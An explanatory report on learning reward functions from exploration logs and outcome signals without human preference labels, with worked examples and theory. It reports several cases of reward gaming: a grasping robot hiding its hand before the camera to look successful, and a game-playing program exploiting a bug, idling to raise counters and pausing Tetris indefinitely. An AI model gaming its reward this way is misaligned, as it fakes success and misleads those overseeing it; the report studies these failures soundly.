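# Learning Reward Functions from Exploration Data and Outcomes, without Human Preference Labels

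## Rewards, recorded behaviour and outcome signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by acting, receiving a number that grades what it did, called the reward, and changing its behaviour to increase that number. In a video game, the score can often serve as the reward. A robot in an office corridor or a language model halfway through a proof has no built-in score, so engineers have to create one.

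Engineers can build a reward function from the logs of an agent that performs badly. They note the outcome of each recording, such as how far the agent got, whether it crashed and whether it finished, then fit a function whose scores agree with those outcomes. Nobody has to compare two recordings and pick the better one. The logs are easy to collect because a bad agent can run unattended for hours. Whether the function rewards what its designers wanted is harder to establish, and depends a good deal on what the log recorded and how the agent behaved.

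### Agents, policies and rewards

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it cannot change at will. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gives a toy example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the robot's state is either "battery high" or "battery low", and it takes one of three actions: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the battery is low, go home to recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot.

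A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A run, which most papers call a trajectory, is one recorded sequence of states and actions from start to end. Runs often end with a terminal event, such as a fall, a crash or arrival at the goal, and otherwise end at a time limit.

The reward r_t grades the single step t. The return is the total for the run:

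G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. At γ = 1 the return is a plain sum, so three steps with a reward of 1 each give 3; at γ = 0.9 the same steps give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Value, finally, is the return one should expect from a state onward if the agent follows a stated policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

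V_π(s) = E_π[G | s_0 = s],

where E_π stands for the average over all the chance in the policy and in the environment.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and the difference matters here because engineers can use a function fitted to outcomes as either one. The opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, *Introduction*, separates them by time. A reward measures how good the present moment is, whereas a value is a prediction of future reward that the agent has to estimate from experience. A state can give no reward now and still have a high value because good states tend to follow it. For example, the can-collecting robot receives no reward on its way home to recharge, but going home may be its best action when its battery is nearly flat. A value also depends on the agent's policy. If the robot followed a worse policy, the value of every state might drop, although collecting a can would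 still give a reward of 1.

Many algorithms put the reward to work through values. After each step from state s to the next state s′, the program corrects its estimate a little:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the program's previous estimate of the return from s and its new estimate, which is based on the reward r and the next state. The parameter η sets the size of the correction. Over many steps, these corrections spread the effect of a late reward back to the earlier states that led to it. A closely related rule estimates a value for each action in each state, and the agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable if high returns followed them. All of these algorithms use the reward as a number, without checking whether it matches what the designers intended.

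What they had in mind is the intended objective, written down or not. A measurable quantity that stands in for it is a proxy. Sutton and Barto warn about the gap between the two with a chess program: if it earns reward for taking pieces as well as for winning, it may find a way to take pieces and lose the game. The usual measure of the damage is regret, the amount of intended return that a policy loses compared with the best available policy. If J(π) is the intended return that policy π earns on average, then

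regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π),

where π* is the policy with the largest J.

Historically, designers have written most rewards by hand. In the textbook's examples, a walking robot gets a reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it escapes. Some tasks need only a line of code, but others are surprisingly awkward to write a reward for. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a formula that took two hours to write and was meant to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The formula multiplies backward rotation by a mix of height, motor effort and backward slide. The resulting flip was, by OpenAI's account, a lot less elegant than the one they got by asking a person which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

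### Learning a reward from human comparisons

That second backflip came from the method most people now mean by reward learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy on the current estimate of the reward. The second picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The third fits a neural network r̂ to all the choices so far, and r̂ becomes the new estimate.

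The fit rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Add up the guessed rewards over each clip and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The model takes the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to be

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts r̂ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. To save labour, they trained several copies of the network and asked people about the pairs on which the copies' predictions differed most.

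The method worked well on simulated robots, where agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task came close to agents trained on the true reward. The backflip needed about 900 comparisons. Seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were less consistent. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

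Five hours of a person's time is not much for one game, but each new task requires more, and the person has to stay available during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the agents sometimes behaved strangely. One Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The person can also make mistakes. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

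Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that most work on preference learning for robots replaces the human with an "oracle" because of cost. An oracle is a program that knows the benchmark's true reward and picks the clip with the larger total, so it can't be used for tasks where the reward is unknown. Experiments with real volunteers tend to be small. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five people answered a total of 400 questions about a simulated robot opening a window. PEBBLE, an established preference-learning method, performed poorly with so few answers, and the method that did better started from a hand-written reward.

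Human preference data costs far more for language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits human comparisons with the success of ChatGPT's release and describes them as now one part of a longer training process. In the chapter on preference data, Lambert writes that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and may run for six weeks, with a good share of the early batches thrown away. The comparisons also work best on text from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team can't simply buy them once and keep reusing them.

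### Outcomes in place of comparisons

The alternative starts from data that nobody has judged. It uses a set of N runs, τ_1 to τ_N, collected by a policy that is usually poor, such as a half-trained network, a crude controller or sometimes random motion. Each run τ_i has an outcome signal y_i, a quantity or event that the equipment records by itself, such as distance travelled, a crash or a finished task. Engineers then fit a function f of the state, or of the state and action, so that its scores over a run agree with the run's outcome. The next section explains how one number for a whole run can determine the scores of its separate steps. This report calls f the fitted score, whether a later policy trains on it as a reward or uses it as a value.

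Because f is learned only from those runs, it matters how much of their data matches the states and actions that a later policy will visit, which is called coverage. For example, a random policy in a building may never open a door, and its runs then contain no evidence about what lies behind doors for fitting a score.

People still choose which outcome to log, such as metres rather than noise, and whose purposes that outcome expresses is a question that needs separate treatment. The methods covered here do not, however, use human judgements of particular behaviour, and some closely related methods do. Burchfiel and colleagues, in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (2016), fit a reward to runs that may be quite bad, much as above, but an expert scores each run. Zhu and colleagues fit a cost to the moments when a human supervisor takes over the controls from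 a robot. A log can record the takeover automatically, but the decision to take over is a human judgement.

A pair of answers to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, falls within the scope of this report. Lambert describes how teams build such pairs without annotators, by checking the answers and marking the correct one as preferred, so that the comparison comes from an outcome. In a side experiment in 2017, Christiano and colleagues dropped the comparisons and fitted r̂ directly to the true total reward of each clip. On the simulated robots this did much worse than fitting to comparisons, probably because the totals varied so widely in size, and on the Atari games neither approach was consistently better. This is an early hint that the form of the outcome signal used for fitting can matter as much as removing the human.

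Learning a reward from outcomes is easily confused with several related methods. With a hand-written reward, the designer supplies the formula that scores every step, whereas here the designer supplies only a fact about each run, and the reward for each step has to be learned. Imitation learning copies recorded actions, and inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour would make sense as a good attempt. Both depend on a competent demonstrator. A robot that copies one that falls over will also fall over, but an outcome signal at least records that the fall was a bad result, or that one fall came later than another.

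Curiosity bonuses, or intrinsic rewards, reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states or for being surprised, regardless of the outcome. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a small world in which several such bonuses favour watching a display of random digits over making the one inspection that would reveal something. A curious agent may well produce the log, but its bonus is not part of the outcome. The phrase "exploration data" can also lead readers to confuse learning from outcomes with the method in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That method also starts with old runs that carry no rewards, possibly from a random policy, but it fits its reward model to true rewards that the agent collects later, while practising the new task, and uses the model to fill in the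 missing rewards in the old runs.

The last related method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert calls the newest type of post-training for language models. A program checks each new answer to a mathematics or coding problem, and the result serves directly as the reward, without a fitted reward function. These results become outcome signals in the sense used here when someone stores them with the attempts and fits a scoring function to the collected data, for instance to grade a partial solution that no checker could mark.

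### The courier robot

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A courier robot has 10 steps to carry parcels across a lobby with flower beds. A step on clear floor covers 1 metre, and a step across a flower bed covers 2. The designers want the robot to cover distance, but they also want the flowers to survive, so their intended objective is the number of metres covered minus 5 for each flower-bed step. A clear step is therefore worth 1, and a flower-bed step is worth 2 − 5 = −3. A fall has no penalty of its own, but it ends the run, so the robot loses its remaining steps.

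The outcome signal is only a number of metres. The log contains the states and actions, so a reader can tell which steps crossed a bed and where a fall ended the run, but no instrument records the 5-point penalty. A poor data-gathering policy produced the four runs below. The last column is the designers' undiscounted tally, which is not in the log.

| Run | Steps taken | How it ended | Distance recorded (metres) | Intended return |
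|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 clear | time limit | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 clear | fall | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 clear | fall | 3 | 3 |
| D | 7 clear, then 1 flower bed | fall | 9 | 4 |

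## Fitting a score for each step to one outcome for each run

The courier log has one number for each run, but the algorithms that train a policy need one for each step. Engineers could skip the fitting and assign the whole outcome to the last step, so that run A has a reward of 0 on each of its first nine steps and 10 on the tenth. Training on that reward works in principle, but slowly, because each pass of corrections to the values carries the 10 only one step further back. Until it reaches the early steps, the agent cannot tell a good fourth step from a bad one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from chemistry, in which a program that designs molecules can measure the result only after the last of a long series of changes.

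Both of the usual solutions assume that every step has a hidden score and that a run's outcome depends on the sum of those scores. Write S_i for the sum over run τ_i:

S_i = f(s_0, a_0) + f(s_1, a_1) + …

Engineers can then look for an f that makes each sum S_i equal the recorded outcome y_i, or one that only gives the larger sum to the better outcome of two runs.

### Matching the totals

Return decomposition makes the sums equal to the outcomes by least squares. It picks the f that minimises

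L(f) = (1/N) Σ_i (y_i − S_i)².

In practice f is a neural network. The program scores every step of a run, adds up the scores, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the sum and the outcome. A policy then trains on f as if it were an ordinary reward.

On the courier log, let f depend only on the floor, with c for a clear step and b for a flower-bed step. The squared gaps add up to

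(10c − 10)² + (6c − 6)² + (3c − 3)² + (7c + b − 9)²,

which is zero at c = 1 and b = 2 and nowhere else. No instrument recorded that a step across a bed covers 2 metres. The fit works it out from run D, where 7 clear steps account for only 7 of the 9 metres. All the evidence about beds comes from that one run, though, and if its odometer had read 8, the fitted score for a bed would be 1. The 2 is also a score for distance only. The designers would have put −3 there.

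Ren and colleagues list outcomes that suit this method: the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes, and the number of products a machine makes in an hour. These all add up over steps. But they call the fitting problem "ill-posed", because a log has far fewer outcomes than steps. The courier example avoids this problem only because f had two unknowns and there were four runs to determine them. A network that reads camera images could give each of the log's 27 steps its own score, and infinitely many sets of scores would match the four totals exactly.

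Their remedy began as a way to avoid the computing time needed to score every step of a long run. For each run, the program draws K steps at random, multiplies their average score by the length of the run and compares the result with the outcome. Ren and colleagues prove that this is the same, on average, as ordinary least squares plus a penalty on how much the scores vary within a run, and that the penalty grows as K shrinks. When K = 1 and all runs are the same length, the best f gives each step the average outcome per step of the runs that contain it. The courier's runs differ in length, but the same averaging rule would give a clear step 1.03 and a bed step 1.125. Bed steps still score higher, but by much less than they should, because the 7 clear steps in run D share the credit for its extra metre. Ren and colleagues nevertheless found that the penalty was crucial to their results on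 simulated robots, which suggests that scores blurred in this way can be more useful for training than sharper ones that the data barely support.

Return decomposition goes back to *RUDDER* (2018), which also describes an ideal way to divide up the total. Each step's score should equal the change in the expected final outcome, which is the difference between one action value and the next. A step that makes a fall likely would then get a negative score immediately, rather than when the robot hits the floor. Like any value, this ideal score depends on the policy. More recent work mostly still sums the step scores but fits f differently. For instance, *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) measures how closely each step's reward resembles the previous one's in several simulated robot tasks, and fits the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in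 which similar inputs get similar values.

### Matching only the order

The ranking method uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, but the outcome takes the place of the person who chose the better clip. The program picks f to minimise

L(f) = −Σ log [exp(S_i) / (exp(S_i) + exp(S_j))], summed over the pairs with y_i > y_j.

With the scores from the previous fit, run D totals 9 and run B totals 6. The model therefore gives D a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.953 of beating B, and the pair adds only 0.049 to the loss. Runs A and D are closer, at 10 and 9, so the model gives A a probability of only 0.731 of beating D, and that pair adds 0.313. Most of the change in the scores during training comes from close pairs like this one.

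The outcome now only has to rise whenever the sum of the step scores rises, so it could be a grade or a finishing position as well as a distance. A single unusually long run also can't dominate the fit.

The order of the runs carries less information than their distances. Doubling every score keeps the order the same and lowers the loss, because each correct prediction becomes more confident, so the data don't fix the scale. More seriously, the ranking barely constrains b, the score for a bed step. If a clear step scores 1, every value of b between −1 and 3 puts all six pairs of runs in the right order. A robot trained on the score would steer around the beds at b = 0 and seek them out at b = 2, yet both values fit the four runs equally well. A fifth run with 5 clear steps and 1 bed step, covering 7 metres in all, would narrow the range considerably. It would beat run B in the same number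 of steps, so b would have to be more than 1. The four runs already rule out the designers' value of −3, which would give D a total of 4 and put it behind B, contradicting the distances.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) showed that this loss can work with bad runs. Its method, T-REX, takes a set of runs ordered from worst to best, fits f to the order, and trains a new policy on f. A person can supply the order, but the robot experiments took it from each run's true return, which is an outcome in the sense used here. The runs came from an agent at successive stages of its training, and T-REX was given only the worst of them, as few as 9 runs of 1,000 steps each. Across the robot and Atari tasks, the new policy often performed more than twice as well as the best run T-REX was given. For the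 robots, the final reward also included a standard hand-written penalty on joint effort, which did not produce forward motion by itself.

Nine runs make only 36 pairs, too few to train a network. Brown and colleagues therefore cut out short excerpts, 50 steps long for the robots, and labelled 5,000 pairs of excerpts according to which whole run was better. This makes some labels wrong. In the courier log, for example, runs A and B each contain an excerpt of three clear steps. The excerpts are identical, but A's would be labelled better because run A was better overall. Over thousands of pairs such errors partly cancel, while steps that are more common in good runs appear more often in the excerpts labelled better. Like the clear steps in run D, these steps may still get credit that belongs to other steps in the same runs.

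### What the totals leave undetermined

If the score can depend on how far the robot has already gone, run A totals 10 whether every step scores 1 or the last step scores 10 and the others score 0. Giving the whole distance as the score on the last step also reproduces the totals of runs B, C and D. No number of run totals can distinguish these two scores.

The difference between them is an example of potential-based shaping, a definition that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit to Ng and colleagues (1999). Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, that is 0 wherever a run ends. Then change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

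r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the shaping terms cancel except for −Φ(s_0), because arriving in a state adds its potential and leaving subtracts it. The remaining term depends only on where the run started, so shaping never changes which policy is best.

For the courier, we can set γ = 1 and define Φ as minus the number of metres covered so far, with Φ equal to 0 once a run ends, including at the time limit. A clear step from 3 metres to 4 now earns 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The last step of run A starts at 9 metres, so it earns 1 + 0 + 9 = 10.

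This guarantee holds only if the fit and the later training use the same discount. Ren and colleagues follow the common practice of fitting plain totals and then training with a discount. On the courier log, the two scores would then rank runs A and D differently. At γ = 0.9, a score of 1 per metre gives run A a return of 6.51 and run D 6.17. If the whole distance is scored on the last step, A gets 3.87 and D gets 4.30. D ranks higher in the second case because it falls over sooner, so its score is discounted over fewer steps.

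Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what different kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function, even when the data is unlimited. Noisy comparisons here are comparisons that are wrong as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

| Data | What remains undetermined about the reward |
|---|---|
| Exact return of every whole run | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start; steps that no run can reach |
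| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only steps that are impossible |
| Noise-free comparisons of whole runs | At least the overall scale, shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and steps that no run can reach |

Noise helps when a judge makes more mistakes on runs that are close, because the frequency of mistakes then shows how close the runs are. Comparisons of odometer readings have no such noise. A 10-metre run always ranks above a 9-metre run, and so does a 1,000-metre run, so the ranking doesn't show the size of the gap. Rankings by outcome therefore belong in the last row of the table, and engineers who have the distances usually lose information by keeping only the order.

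Most of this ambiguity doesn't matter for finding the best policy in the same environment. The exception is ambiguity left by noise-free comparisons, which give only the order of the runs. That order doesn't determine whether an agent should choose a guaranteed middling run or an even chance of a good or a bad one.

A move to a different environment is riskier, particularly if the engineers kept a value instead of a reward. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Its value reflects only the average of the two rewards, so raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 leaves the value unchanged. In a building where the same action always leads to the first state, the score is wrong by 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a reward may depend on the next state, data of this kind don't constrain the reward at all wherever the new environment behaves differently.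 Whole-run returns are more informative here because runs through the two states have different totals.

### How many runs it takes

If one outcome stands in for a hundred step rewards, a log might need vastly more runs to make up for it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it need not. They fit f by least squares on the totals, exactly as above, and ask how wrong f can be about the average return of a new policy π. With high probability the error is at most a constant times

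H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|F| / δ) / N),

where H is the length of a run, N the number of runs, |F| the number of candidate functions and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the data-gathering policy did.

C compares single steps rather than whole runs. Imagine ten rooms in a row, each with a left and a right door into the next. The data-gathering policy chooses a door by coin toss in each room, and the new policy always goes left. The new policy uses each left door twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But its complete run, left ten times, appears in the log only once in every 1,024 runs on average. Earlier analyses of learning from whole runs generally depended on this 1,024, which doubles with every extra room.

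Even if f scores early steps too high and later steps too low, it can still match a run's total, so it is not obvious why single steps should be enough. Suppose f overrates the steps leading to a certain room by a total of 3 and underrates the steps after it by the same amount. A run that reached the room by another route, without the first error, would have a total that is off by 3. To match the whole log, f must therefore overrate every well-used route into the room by 3. This error is a potential attached to the room, and it cancels over the new policy's runs as well.

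The proof assumes that outcomes are sums of step rewards, that the right f is among the candidates, and that C is finite for every policy that later training might produce. Jia and colleagues concluded that any practical advantage of step rewards probably came from weak algorithms, not from missing information.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that this was a little too optimistic. To get within ε of the best policy, a learner with one outcome per run needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs, against a known minimum of H³/ε² with a reward at every step. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 times as many runs for a task of 100 steps. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of H, even in a simple environment with two actions, deterministic transitions and good coverage. The dependence on H stays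 the same when noisy comparisons replace the totals. Their algorithm also handles thin coverage better. For each policy it considers, it favours rewards and values that fit the logged data but rate the policy low, then improves the policy against that pessimistic estimate.

A learner can need far more runs when the outcome isn't a sum of the step scores. Ren and Xie consider a task that succeeds only if every step succeeds, with a log that records only whether each run succeeded. In the worst case, a learner needs more than 260,000 runs to do reasonably well on a 20-step task, and each further step doubles that number, because a run with one mistake gets the same label as a run with twenty. This is a serious problem for using "did it finish?" as the outcome, at least where a poor policy almost never finishes.

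A learner can still use a yes-or-no outcome if near misses succeed more often than hopeless attempts. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the probability of a good label is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of features of the run. The learner gathers its own runs, and its total regret grows with the square root of their number, so 100 times as many runs cut the average regret per run to about a tenth. The guarantee weakens quickly as the weights grow. With large weights, a small change in the features can turn almost certain failure into almost certain success, which is close to the all-or-nothing task.

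Most methods in this area fit the reward first and then train on it, which can fail when the agent also has to collect data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that a wrong reward can send such an agent to places where new runs never expose the mistake, no matter how many it collects. Their own algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together. They also construct a two-step task in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more runs than step rewards as the number of unknown parameters grows. This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, whose log already covers what the new policy will do.

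All of these results depend heavily on the recorded states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes recent work on a learner that sees only the total reward of each run, not its states and actions. In the worst case, the learner's regret grows exponentially with the length of the run.

In experiments on mathematics, step labels have tended to work better than outcome labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained models to pick the best of 500 solutions to each problem, and those trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcomes at every size of dataset. Part of the reason may be that a flawed argument can still reach a right answer, so the correctness of an answer is not a sum of the correctness of its steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that a model that checks chains of n steps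 needs about n / ln n times as many labelled examples if it is trained on outcomes rather than steps. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps, which matches the ratio the paper measured, and 21.7 times as many for 100. This gap is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which rules out exponential gaps but allows ones that grow with the length of the run.

### Distance as the outcome

Distance is the outcome that suits these methods best, because the distances covered on each step add up to the total for the run. For the same reason, it often makes the methods unnecessary. If a robot's odometer can measure the distance covered on each step, engineers can use that reading as the reward instead of fitting one.

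Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, did this with a small electric car. The car received its forward speed as a reward at every step, rather than one outcome per run, and the run ended when the safety driver took control. Speed added up over time is distance, so the total matches their description of the reward as the distance travelled before the driver intervenes. Kendall and colleagues chose this reward by hand. The car used a standard algorithm to learn a policy and an estimate of value, and the better of its two versions also learned a compressed description of the camera image.

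The car drove at up to 10 km/h along a 250-metre stretch of private road, and the task was to stay in its lane.

| Policy | Training | Metres per intervention | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 runs, 37 minutes | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 runs, 15 minutes | none needed | 0 |

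These are the best results for each policy, on one road, after Kendall and colleagues had tuned the settings in a simulator. They still show that a policy can learn from a distance reward with little driving when the task is this simple. The paper equates the value of a state with the average distance to the next infraction, which is only roughly right because, with a discount of 0.9, a metre ten steps ahead counts for about a third of a metre now. The value therefore mostly reflects the next few metres.

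The distance reward also depended on the safety driver's judgment. The driver decided when the car was beyond recovery, and discarded runs that ended for other reasons, such as another vehicle wanting to use the road. Kendall and colleagues point out that the reward does not depend on where the car is supposed to go, and that a car might avoid difficult turns to keep its distance up. They add that the reward becomes less informative as the driving improves, because interventions become rare.

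Engineers still write rewards like this by hand for much more capable systems. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroVLN*, train an agent to follow written directions through simulated environments. A large vision-language model decides where to go, and a smaller network turns each decision into movement. The reward for each round of decision and movement is a weighted sum of four hand-written terms: one for success, one for reaching the goal area for the first time, one for discovering relevant objects, and one for progress. If d is the walking distance to the goal and D is usually the distance at the start, the progress term is

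D / (D + d_after) − D / (D + d_before).

This is a difference of potentials, so the intermediate terms cancel over a run, as they do in shaping. An agent that starts 10 metres away and reaches the goal collects 0.5 in total, whatever route it takes. If it stops halfway, it collects 0.17. In true shaping the potential would drop to 0 at the end and cancel that 0.17, but here the agent keeps it. Huang and colleagues intend this because all the attempts at a hard task may fail, and if only success were rewarded, they would all score zero and the agent would learn nothing from them.

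Huang and colleagues write a reward for every round, then add up the rewards in each attempt. The agent tries each task 8 times, and the program compares each attempt's total with the average of the other 7. The difference becomes the grade for every decision and movement in that attempt. Huang and colleagues explain that accurate grades for individual rounds are hard to estimate, because success depends on decisions and movements across many rounds. With a shared grade, good rounds in a below-average attempt get a negative grade, and the method relies on 512 attempts in each training step to average out the error.

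## Scores learned from what increases over time

The outcomes so far came from an instrument, such as an odometer, or from a program that knows the right answer. Some methods need only a clock. They assume that later moments of a run are better than earlier ones, so the order of time supplies the labels. In the most common version, frame t of a video with T frames gets the label

y_t = t / T,

and a network learns to predict that number from the images. Researchers call the prediction progress. Every frame has its own label, so engineers have no total to divide among the steps, and a single run is enough to start fitting. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey, describe the order of time as the usual source of progress labels when no human annotates the data.

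The assumption is sensible for a run that succeeded, but on the runs of a poor policy it can give a high score to anything that tends to happen just before a failure. Suppose engineers label each of the courier robot's 27 steps by its position in its run, then fit one score to clear steps and another to flower-bed steps. The 26 clear steps occur throughout their runs, and their labels average 0.56. The only flower-bed step came at the end of run D, just before the fall, so it scores 1. A robot trained on these scores would head for the flowers because the flower-bed step came last in its run, not because of the extra metre.

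Most progress methods therefore take their labels from runs that succeeded. This brings back the competent demonstrator that outcome signals were supposed to replace, and it leaves the outcome signal with a smaller job, which is to pick the runs worth labelling. (Time can also order whole runs, if a learner improves as it trains, but that belongs with the other ways of ranking runs.)

### Learning to win from 2,048 bytes

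Tom Murphy's *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) is an early example. Its scores are unusually easy to inspect because they are lists of numbers in a game console's memory. Murphy wrote two programs for the Nintendo Entertainment System. The first, learnfun, uses a short recording to work out which numbers go up when someone plays well. The second, playfun, presses buttons to increase those numbers. The programs are real, although the paper appeared on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference.

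The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games store important values at fixed locations in this memory. In Super Mario Bros., where the player runs and jumps to the right through a series of levels, separate bytes hold the number of lives, the current world and the level within that world. Murphy ignored the picture and sound, and assumed that winning always makes some value in memory go up.

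One byte is rarely enough to measure progress. For example, level 4 of world 1 leads to level 1 of world 2, so the level number drops as the player advances. Murphy therefore used a lexicographic ordering, which compares lists of bytes the way a dictionary compares words. Later bytes matter only when the earlier ones tie.

To build one, learnfun starts with an empty list and looks at pairs of consecutive frames that tie on the list so far. It adds a randomly chosen byte that never falls across those pairs and rises across at least one of them, and repeats this until no byte qualifies. Three invented frames are enough to see how it works:

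| Frame | World | Level | Position on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 40 |

World goes first in the list because it never falls, whereas level falls from 4 to 1 and position falls from 90 to 10. Level goes second because it rises between frames 1 and 2, which tie on world. No ties remain, so the list is complete.

A list built this way can never decrease during the recording. That is too strict for real play, because Mario sometimes has to walk left to get around an obstacle. So learnfun builds many lists from different slices of the recording. It makes 50 from the whole recording and 3 from each tenth of it. Others use only every 100th, 250th or 1,000th frame, which tends to skip brief decreases. Murphy thought the lists from every 100th frame looked best.

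The lists then need weights, because some of them hardly track the game at all. For each list, learnfun sorts all the values it took during the recording, so that every frame gets a fraction between 0, for the lowest value, and nearly 1, for the highest. The weight is

w = fraction at the last frame − fraction at the first frame,

and a negative weight becomes 0. An early version of the code subtracted 0 instead of the fraction at the first frame. A list that fell from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore got a weight of 0.5 when it should have got none. Murphy noticed the mistake only while writing the paper, after about six weekends spent mostly on the search, and correcting it improved the play enormously.

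Murphy's program, playfun, chooses buttons without training a policy. It runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, so it can save the game, try some buttons and go back. Eight buttons give 256 combinations for each frame, and the console shows 60 frames a second. When playfun picked the best combination for the next frame alone, Mario twitched on the spot, because one frame of input rarely changes anything that soon.

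The working version cuts the recording into ten-frame pieces and joins them into 40 possible futures, each 50 to 800 frames long. It tries the first ten frames of each future as an opening, tests every future after each opening, and keeps the opening that allows the largest rise in the weighted lists. It then replaces the worst futures. An hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play.

### What the numbers captured

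Murphy tuned playfun on Super Mario Bros. It finished the first level every time and the second level on each of about three attempts with the corrected weights, but it had little success on the third level. It also found a bug in how the game handles contact with enemies, which counts as a stomp whenever Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. Playfun used this to bounce up to a platform he could not otherwise have reached. With the same settings, it cleared more levels of Bubble Bobble than Murphy had in the recording, so the scores were clearly useful for more than copying the player.

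The lists also left out some information. On the third level, Mario jumped straight into the first small pit. Murphy's explanation is that the lists did not include lives, so dying only set Mario back a short distance to the start of the screen, and the other futures probably led to no progress. A list includes a byte only if it rises at least once in the recording, so a number of lives that only stays level or falls is never included.

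The opposite problem was bytes that rise whatever the player does. Games store frame counts and music positions, and these counters fit the definition of winning perfectly. At one stage of development, all of playfun's futures converged on pressing nothing, since waiting made the counters go up. Murphy limited the weights of the button sequences and kept a few futures completely random, which contained the problem but left the counters in the score.

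Winning in The Karate Kid means reducing the opponent's health, but no list could represent a number that should fall. The program used its strongest kicks immediately, sometimes faced the wrong way, and lost in the final round, which was further than Murphy's recording went. Murphy considered also allowing bytes to count downwards, but this risks overfitting, because with enough bytes and both directions available, something will fit almost any short recording.

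Playfun did worst at Tetris. Placing a piece earns a few points, so playfun stacked the pieces as quickly as it could and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Pausing is a good move under this score if every way of continuing ends in defeat. Playfun also paused in difficult positions in Bubble Bobble, where Murphy suspected that the music counter made a paused game register as modest progress.

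All of these scores came from recordings of Murphy playing, so the data came from a competent player. As future work, Murphy proposed starting without a recording. The program would press buttons at random, find which bytes it could raise, fit lists to those bytes, play to raise them further, and repeat. Murphy expected menus and memory initialization to be obstacles. Counters would probably be another, because a timer rises as steadily in random play as in good play, while the score and position may barely change when play is random.

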